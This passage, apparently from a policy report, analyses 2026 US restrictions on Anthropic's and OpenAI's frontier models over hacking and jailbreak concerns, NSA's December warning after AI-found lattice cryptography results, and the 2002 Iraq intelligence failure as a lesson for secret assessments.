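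The administration argues that it had no better tool. Sacks said the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. If the danger had been as serious as officials believed, months of rule-making would have been far too slow. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

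### Why the government lifted the controls

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users, and found suitable safeguards in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind.

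Anthropic responded in part with a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick said he lifted the ban because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks.

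However, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official set a different condition on the first day. He said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Nobody has said publicly whether it did. The new classifier probably mattered less than the promises, because a patch for a known, narrow jailbreak would not have much reassured officials who feared an unknown, broader one.

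### GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the officials' request, it first released the models to a small group whose members it disclosed to the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations.

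TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office raised the concerns. According to that report, the government approved customers case by case, and the delay was meant to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile groups and governments could use the models. No public source names an agency that did this work or describes any findings.

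The only detailed assessment available from that time is OpenAI's own. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. It found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete attack unaided. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the company's top risk level for hacking. OpenAI did not publicly dispute any government finding, but it objected to the process, which it said should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them.

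CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. CAISI's results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests changed anything or the government just had no further reason to wait.

OpenAI had no legal duty to comply. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had given a "green light", and a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". Another official, however, had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" it (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls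 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary route.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the scheme as voluntary in name only but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. The description seems fair, because one company did not agree to a request and lost its product for almost three weeks, and the next company agreed. No published test result explains why one received an order and the other a request.

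### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause serious harm if its developer released it freely. If officials restrict a harmless model, they impose a needless cost *C*. If they restrict a dangerous one, they avoid a loss *L*, after subtracting what the restriction itself costs. Restricting is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

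If the loss is four times the cost, officials should restrict the model when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the loss equals the cost, the threshold is 50 per cent.

A test's accuracy is not the same as *p*. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

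| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are dangerous, so *p* is one third for a flagged model. Most flags are false because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. At this value of *p*, a restriction is justified if *L* is more than twice *C*.

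A model that passes the test still has a 1.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so officials who think a missed danger is more than 72 times as bad as a needless restriction would restrict every model, whatever the test showed. Officials who think a missed danger is less than twice as bad would restrict none on this evidence. The test can change decisions only for officials whose view falls between those two thresholds.

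If the two tests' errors are independent, a second positive result from an equally accurate test would raise *p* from one third to about 69 per cent, enough to justify a restriction even if *C* and *L* are equal. But if NSA only confirmed that Amazon's jailbreak worked, it would have got the same result whether the jailbreak was dangerous or trivial, and *p* would not have changed.

### The costs of both errors

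If the Fable alarm was false, the controls harmed cybersecurity defenders first. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Even parts of NSA lost a tool they were using. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said such abrupt withdrawals defeat the government's programme for selling American AI abroad.

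Taking a product offline because of a reported jailbreak may also make rival companies more reluctant to report jailbreaks in their own products, an effect officials may overlook.

If the alarm was justified, leaving Fable online would have let criminals and foreign agencies use a Mythos-level model before most organisations had patched the flaws it could find. DW reports that officials had the same worry about GPT-5.6 and mentioned Russia and China. Anthropic could have limited the damage by watching for misuse and closing accounts, but it could not have undone a data theft or a hospital shutdown.

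Someone who thought Anthropic was probably right could still have supported the order. If *L* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is about 2 per cent, and few people could have been about 98 per cent sure on 12 June that no serious jailbreak existed. But the same reasoning applies to every powerful model, because no developer can promise perfect safeguards. Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all models, like all software, will have flaws that need patching. Officials can answer that they meant to apply the standard only to models at Mythos's level, but they have not published a test for that level.

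### Other models, pauses and staged access

Restricting one model achieves less if attackers can use another. Suppose *L* is four times *C*, but half of that loss would happen anyway because other models can do the same work. *L* then falls to twice *C*, and the threshold rises to one third, which equals *p* for a flagged model. Anthropic's comparison with other models therefore matters, but it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so attackers had no equal substitute for the capabilities a universal jailbreak would have unlocked.

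The benefit of restricting a model does not last. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which suggests that the benefit may shrink within months. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Delaying that spread can still help if defenders use the extra time.

A short restriction does less damage than a long one, but it also prevents less harm. If a pause lasts a tenth as long, does a tenth of the damage and prevents a tenth of the harm, the threshold for imposing it stays the same. A pause improves the balance of benefit and damage only when somebody uses the time to run a better test, repair the safeguards or patch vulnerable systems. The official who wanted government systems strengthened first made this kind of argument, which is probably the best one for the order.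 It would have been easier to accept if the government had said what it was repairing and how long that would take.

A closed model can return to service within a day, as Fable did. Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, so officials have to decide before the release and have more reason to be cautious. But even a reversible restriction has lasting effects, because foreign customers now know that an American model can become unavailable overnight.

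Staged access can make a restriction worthwhile when a full ban is not. Suppose that *C* and *L* are equal, so a full ban on a flagged model is not worthwhile. If selected defenders keep the model, three-quarters of the cost might disappear while the restriction still prevents nine-tenths of the loss. The threshold then falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.9), or about 22 per cent, and the restriction becomes worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but staged access lowers the threshold whenever the selected defenders get much of the benefit and few of them leak the model.

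On the public evidence, Commerce should have started with a list of approved users on 12 June instead of leaving everyone without the models for two weeks. Mythos 5 already went only to selected partners, so a list existed in some form. A few days' pause for Fable would be easier to defend, since officials needed time to find out how serious the jailbreak was. Rasser (2026) argues more broadly in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies for such cases.

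Under a restricted release, someone has to choose which defenders get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 never defines "trusted partners". Officials could use that freedom to reward political allies or large companies. A small water utility may need the model more than a bank does but have nobody in Washington to ask for it. The choice can also create a security risk. The telecom company that alarmed the White House had received Mythos under a restricted release.

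## Warning the public about AI and cryptography in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected encryption already in use. This time officials warned the people at risk rather than restricting a model. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards, and many readers assumed that NSA was referring to it, though NSA did not say whether it was.

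### Encryption, quantum computers and lattices

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two computers that have never been in contact must first agree on a key over a line that others may be tapping. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, an old and widely used method, works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Digital signatures, which show that a message or software update is genuine, rely on similar problems.

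*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems and break RSA and its main rivals. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

Many of the new methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points. A typical problem is to identify the grid point close to a given position. This is easy on a sheet of paper, but no practical method is known for doing it in hundreds of dimensions. Designers can make a lattice more efficient by giving it extra algebraic structure, though attackers may be able to exploit that structure. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the internet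 company Cloudflare.

### Anthropic's four papers

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November and credited the results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is, in theory, faster than earlier methods. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the new method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is dramatically slower. The company tried to extend it into a practical attack and failed.

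A method can be better in theory but useless in practice because of how the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem. For example, suppose an old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a lattice of size *n*, and a new one needs 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The 20 is invented, but the formula for Anthropic's method has the same general shape as the second one.

| Lattice size *n* | Old method | New method |
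|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |

The new method has a large advantage at size 4,096 but a large disadvantage at size 256, which is the size of each structured part of the lattice in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The stronger versions add more parts instead of enlarging each one, so choosing a stronger version does not bring users closer to the sizes at which the new method would have the advantage.

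This explanation comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers who examined the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack's scale "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards themselves.

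The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography, especially the slower, unstructured kind. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

The main result is not yet settled. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that no independent human mathematician had yet checked the proofs. Anthropic also published them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. The computer check confirms that each proof establishes a formal statement of the result, but only AI models have compared those formal statements with the papers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post from July, had already warned that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem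 is worded.

The post also pointed out that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code. That summer, Anthropic's model had found such an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the standards process. Nobody can run the lattice attack because the computer it needs does not exist, so it has to be checked by hand, which is slow. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Claude had taken about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of another encryption method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The review group had two weeks to check all four lattice papers.

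### The dates

Anthropic gave its results to several members of the review group on 16 November. Rumours followed, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. On Sunday 29 November an Anthropic engineer made the speculation worse by posting a link to the group's website. He then said that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything.

Accounts differ on how soon the official warning followed the papers. ETV Bharat dates Anthropic's statement to 1 December and says the companies' statement of support came "just a day after" the papers, probably because of time zones. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the papers came out on the night of Monday 30 November in the United States, when it was already Tuesday in India. The agencies published their warnings two days later, on Wednesday 2 December.

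The government had more time than that because Anthropic showed it the results before publication, though Anthropic has not said when. If officials received the results at the same time as the cryptographers, the officials had 16 days. If the warning was about other discoveries, nobody outside the government knows how long the agencies spent on them.

The NSA may also have published that week because a deadline was approaching. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. A reminder 30 days beforehand would have made sense even without a discovery.

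### Two official texts on one day

NSA signed both texts, one jointly with CISA and the National Cyber Director and the other alone.

| | Joint statement | NSA's own advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Technology companies and critical infrastructure, including banks, energy companies and health care | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems |
| Assessment | No "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography | "A significant threat", taken together with quantum computing |
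| Request | Work with government to upgrade systems quickly | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |
| Technical instructions | None | A list of actions, with separate detailed guidance |
| Discoveries identified | None | None |

The two assessments are compatible. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and replacing the encryption in a large organisation takes years. But the joint wording, that the threat is not "immediate and widespread", leaves open a threat that is immediate for a few systems, or one that will affect many systems later. "Neither immediate nor widespread" would have ruled out both.

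The texts also gave financial firms less guidance than operators of national security systems. NSA can give orders about those systems, but a bank is responsible for its own encryption. The joint statement gave financial firms no timetable or technical requirements (The Paypers, 2026), so a bank that wanted to know what to do had to follow instructions meant for classified and military networks.

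### Which discoveries the agencies meant

By 3 December the government had not identified the discoveries or confirmed that they were Anthropic's, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. NSA wrote that "companies", in the plural, had made disclosures, and a second company could be OpenAI. In a footnote, the review group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use an OpenAI result about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. These attacks would run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than experts had thought possible. The warning may therefore have been based on only two theoretical results from two companies.

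Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, seemed to be describing something more serious. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," and reports that he said the company could not yet give all the details. On 1 December, Cloudflare's researchers had called Anthropic's published work "purely theoretical". Prince may have taken the same papers more seriously than they did, but it seems more likely that he had heard about something unpublished, since he would have no reason to withhold the details of papers that anyone could download.

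The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes two possible explanations from Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor. A laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA and similar methods, or NSA might be worried about lattices. NSA's guidance fits neither very well. It still directs operators to ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the strongest versions of the two lattice standards, which would be odd advice if the agency had lost confidence in lattices. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that NSA also accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, so the agency evidently doesn't think RSA is broken. The guidance would fit a smaller improvement in attacks on RSA, enough to endanger shorter keys. NSA could also have issued it without any new attack, because it had told operators to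 remove several methods that it did not approve for their systems anyway.

### The response

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement saying that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and are helping others to carry it out. Their support matters in practice because they run much of the software and computing that other organisations would have to upgrade. It is weaker as evidence of danger, because the companies gave no findings of their own, some of them sell services that customers would need for the upgrade, and at least two had made disclosures that might have prompted the warning.

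Cryptocurrency investors were not NSA's audience, but they reacted strongly because Bitcoin and Ethereum use methods that a quantum computer could break. One investor called for moving to post-quantum cryptography "immediately". A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* thought the false rumour about RSA had prompted NSA's advisory. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

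Cryptographers had been asking for calm since the papers appeared. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that the findings should "absolutely not" cause panic about banking and similar systems. Daniele Micciancio, another member, said that organisations that abandoned the change would keep using methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. These reassurances concern Anthropic's papers, so they do not show whether the agencies knew of something worse.

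Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said organisations with sensitive data should speed up their plans but keep a measured approach. Hours before the papers came out, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

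### Likelihood, confidence and evidence

American intelligence standards require analysts to explain how likely an event is and how good their evidence is. Those standards presumably do not bind a press statement, and the Five Eyes cyber agencies did not follow them in their June warning either, but they help show what this statement left out. It found no "immediate and widespread threat" without giving a probability, level of confidence or timeframe, and the only basis it stated was that the agencies had consulted the companies. Readers cannot tell whether officials thought an attack was very unlikely or just could not predict when one would happen, or whether anyone independent had checked the discoveries.

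The agencies could have been clearer without revealing any mathematics. With an invented judgement, a warning might have read:

> AI companies have shown us results that weaken some encryption in theory. We judge that attackers are very unlikely to use these results to break approved encryption before the end of 2027. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because independent experts have not finished checking the results. Operators should speed up their migration in any case, because adversaries are storing encrypted data now.

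The last sentence separates the advice from the discoveries. A reader who doubted the judgement could still accept the advice, and later events could prove the judgement wrong.

The review group came much closer to this standard. It identified the attack, estimated the resources it would require, stated what it expected to change and called its work an initial assessment. It gave no probabilities, but other experts could check its reasoning against the published papers.

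### Whether the advice depends on the discoveries

Most of the advice is older than the discoveries. NSA (2022) had told the same audience four years earlier to prepare for quantum-resistant methods. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the change across the federal government. A White House budget office memo from the same month gives civilian agencies these deadlines, according to MeriTalk:

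- By the end of 2030, the most valuable and sensitive systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys.
- By the end of 2031, the same systems must use post-quantum signatures.
- By 2035, agencies should have moved their remaining systems, depending on risk and on what products are available.

Free Press Journal reports that the order brought the whole deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, but this seems to merge the first date with the last. Keys probably come first because messages can be stored now and decrypted later. Suppose an embassy uses RSA to protect a message sent in December 2030 that must stay secret for ten years, and a foreign agency stores a copy. A quantum computer built at any time before December 2040 could expose the message. Changing two years earlier would protect two more years of messages. By contrast, an attacker who wants to forge a signature usually needs to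 have the quantum computer while people still trust the old method.

NSA's advice and the review group's can be judged by what they would achieve if the AI discoveries proved trivial.

| Advice | Value if the discoveries are trivial | Extra value if they are serious |
|---|---|---|
| List every system that uses encryption | Needed before any replacement | Shows which systems are exposed |
| Buy devices whose built-in software checks are quantum-resistant | Avoids replacing hardware that cannot be updated | Protects the device sooner |
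| Make encryption methods easy to replace | Useful whenever any method fails | High, especially if lattices weaken |
| Combine methods based on different mathematics | Guards against an undiscovered flaw in one of them | High, if the other method survives |
| Move faster than planned | Limits the messages that adversaries can store | Could prevent an actual break |

The first four are sound in either case. Only the decision about how much to sacrifice for speed depends heavily on the discoveries. A hurried change can interrupt services, and an organisation that rushes to install ML-KEM with no easy way to replace it would struggle to respond if the lattice attack improved. NSA dealt with this by asking operators to leave enough memory and processing power for later changes.

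### What secrecy cost and protected

If one of the companies had found a usable attack, secrecy protected everyone who had not yet replaced the affected method. It also let the agencies brief firms such as Cloudflare, which can upgrade a large part of the internet at once. NSA may also have wanted secrecy because it reads foreign communications and could use a weakness that foreign governments had not repaired, though no public evidence shows that it had this motive.

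The harms are easier to see. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond* that even the preparations for a calm announcement caused alarm, because people took the existence of a review group as proof of a disaster. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had argued on 20 November that uncertainty about what AI could do to common cryptographic methods "does real damage", partly because organisations might abandon methods that are still sound. He wanted AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successes.

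The agencies may have been justified in keeping the unpublished details secret, but they could still have said whether Anthropic's papers, which were already public, were among the discoveries they meant. If they had said no, foreign governments would have learned that something else existed, but Prince's post had already strongly suggested that.

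## Who can find errors in a secret assessment

When NSA and its partners warned about encryption in December 2026, only people with access to the unnamed discoveries could check whether the warning was justified. The same is true of NSA's classified test of AI models. Even if the test is run carefully, an institution can draw a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, because its staff may rely on one source, never revisit an old assumption, or want a particular answer. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons is an unusually well-documented American example, because two official inquiries later examined the secret papers behind it.

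### The estimate of October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies and normally takes several months to produce. On 9 September 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on Iraq, and the agencies' leaders approved it on 1 October. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no attempt since 1991 to build a nuclear weapon.

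In the first inquiry, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the estimate's major judgements went further than the evidence or had no support in it. All nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the committee approved the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in 2005, and its *Case Study* on Iraq reaches much the same conclusion.

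No outside experts reviewed the draft. The vice-chairman of the council that produced it told the Senate committee's staff that outsiders would only have agreed: "all you could have called in is an amen chorus". But some of the government's own experts disagreed with an important part of the draft.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium-alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the material for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were for small artillery rockets.

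Much of this dispute was about facts that anyone with access could have checked. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists nevertheless told the CIA that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Their two main analysts later admitted they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

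The CIA asked the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test the tubes. Oak Ridge found that they could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year. The department knew of only two organisations, one Russian and one European, that ran more than that.

The CIA also paid contractors to spin the tubes. The estimate cited an early test at 60,000 revolutions per minute, but a working centrifuge of this size would need about 90,000. A corrected report in May 2003, after the invasion, listed 31 tests. Only one tube had reached 90,000 without visible damage, and it had run for 65 minutes. Department of Energy analysts said a usable tube would have to run at that speed for years, so it should be able to survive speeds about 20 per cent higher, or 108,000. Three tubes had deformed at speeds between 95,000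 and 100,100.

When staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked why the CIA had not consulted the Department of Energy about the tests, a CIA analyst replied, "Because we funded it. It was our testing." He added that the CIA had been trying to prove things it wanted to prove.

The published majority on the nuclear question also hid a contradiction. The WMD Commission describes these positions:

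| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No | No |

The CIA and Energy reached the same conclusion, but each rejected the other's reason for it. A reader who saw only that "most agencies" believed in the programme could not have known this. The count also gave no extra weight to expertise. NSA sided with the CIA on the tubes, although centrifuges were not its subject. An interagency committee of nuclear specialists might have exposed the problem, but did not meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the estimate.

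Expertise alone would not have produced the right answer either. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but relied on weak evidence for the rest of its assessment, including a reported uranium deal with Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. The State Department had less technical knowledge but came closest to the truth.

### One source, an old assumption and a coming war

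The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed "Curveball". A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on its reports, and the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001. The number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was. Curveball had invented his story, and the CIA could not interview him until March 2004.

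His reports also affected judgements on other subjects. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The WMD Commission calls this "layering", which means building one judgement on another and leaving out the doubts about the first.

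All this rested on the assumption that Iraq was hiding a nuclear programme. That had once been reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a large one before 1991, and American analysts were determined not to miss another. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts treated the statement as a cover story and therefore as further evidence of a nuclear programme. The United States also more than doubled its imagery collection on Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know this mistook the larger number of pictures for more activity. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if evaluators run three times as many tests this year and find three times as many dangerous behaviours, because the models may be no worse than before.

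Both inquiries looked for political pressure and found no evidence that it had changed the analysts' judgements. This finding calls for some caution because it rests partly on the analysts' own word, and few people would readily admit to having bent a judgement to please the White House. The expectation of war could also influence analysts without an order from any official. The WMD Commission found that it made them readier to assume the worst, and one Energy Department analyst said his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

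Officials then publicly played down the dissents on the tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the Senate committee later found that several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons had no support in the intelligence available at the time. A better estimate might therefore not have prevented the war.

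### What changed afterwards

A 2004 law required the agencies to set up ways to produce alternative analysis. The WMD Commission wanted to go further and create teams "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that such teams were only a partial solution and that analysts also had to test each piece of evidence as it arrived, before they settled on a theory. In September 2004 the CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources, and agencies that supplied sources for a national estimate had to verify their reliability. The written standards for analysts followed in 2007.

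Admitting mistakes was harder. An analyst who went to Iraq in 2003 and concluded that Curveball was a fabricator said his managers were hostile to publishing a correction. CIA analysts came to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005 the agency had still not published a new assessment of them.

These reforms apply to intelligence analysis. When NSA's director designates a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, he is making an administrative decision, and it is unclear whether the standards on sources, alternatives and dissent apply to it. NSA could follow them anyway, but no public document shows that it does.

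### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both cases, a few people with clearances judge technical evidence for officials who mostly can't judge it themselves. Both also involve dual-use technology. Analysts proved that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but not that Iraq wanted them for that. Similarly, a hacking test does not show what a user intends to do.

An AI model is much easier to examine than a foreign weapons programme. The developer usually cooperates, a second team can test an identical copy on the same day, and after a public release thousands of people can try it. If the NSA judged a weak model to be dangerous, outsiders would probably notice the error.

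But retesting would not expose every error. The CIA had the tubes tested repeatedly without changing its mind. It chose the contractors, questioned their method when the first results were unfavourable, and kept the Energy Department's experts out until late. A retest is useful only if someone who doubts the original verdict can design it and make the result known.

Outsiders may find that a model is good or bad at hacking, but they can't tell whether NSA applied its threshold correctly, because the threshold is secret. They also have few chances to correct a false alarm that keeps a model from the public, because only NSA and a few selected partners can then use the model.

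### Objections to NSA's process, and the replies

Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. IAPS reads the order as letting several departments set the threshold, which the director only applies. This reading partly answers Liu's objection, although the officials the director must consult about a designation can't overrule him.

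NSA can also gain early access to a model from a positive verdict, which gives it a reason to prefer a low threshold. In 2002 the CIA had staked its reputation on its assessment of Iraq's aluminum tubes, but a positive verdict would not have given it the equipment it was assessing. No public evidence shows that NSA has chosen a threshold for its own benefit, but such evidence would be hard to find because the standard is secret.

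Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the secrecy but acknowledges that classifying a benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data and any unrepaired flaws out of public reports. These are strong reasons to hide the tasks and detailed findings, but weaker reasons to hide what kind of ability the benchmark measures.

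In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that American export controls have long used published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. An exporter could look up the length of an encryption key and know whether the rules applied. No measure of AI is as good. Earlier American rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can measure this in advance, but a more efficient method may produce the same ability with less computation, and later training can add skills with little extra computation.

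De Mooy therefore regards such a number as a screen that developers can use to tell whether to expect a review. A second public threshold could be the ability that triggers designation, such as carrying out a complete attack on a defended network without help. OpenAI and Microsoft already publish risk levels of roughly this kind.

The usual arguments for classification hardly apply to the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the test. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had access, with no published criteria. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives a new model to its own party before an election and withholds it from the other party. Nobody has reported anything like this happening.

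Defenders can also argue that participation is voluntary, so a developer who distrusts NSA's judgement can decline. That argument has been weaker since June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic's models offline and OpenAI then accepted a limited release. It also doesn't cover third parties, such as a hospital that never agreed to take part but has to wait for a model because NSA misjudged it.

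People with clearances can already check NSA's work. The congressional intelligence committees can ask for classified records, and inspectors general can investigate the agencies from within. Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The committees keep their general power to request records, but they have to know what to ask for.

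### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | Errors it could catch | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
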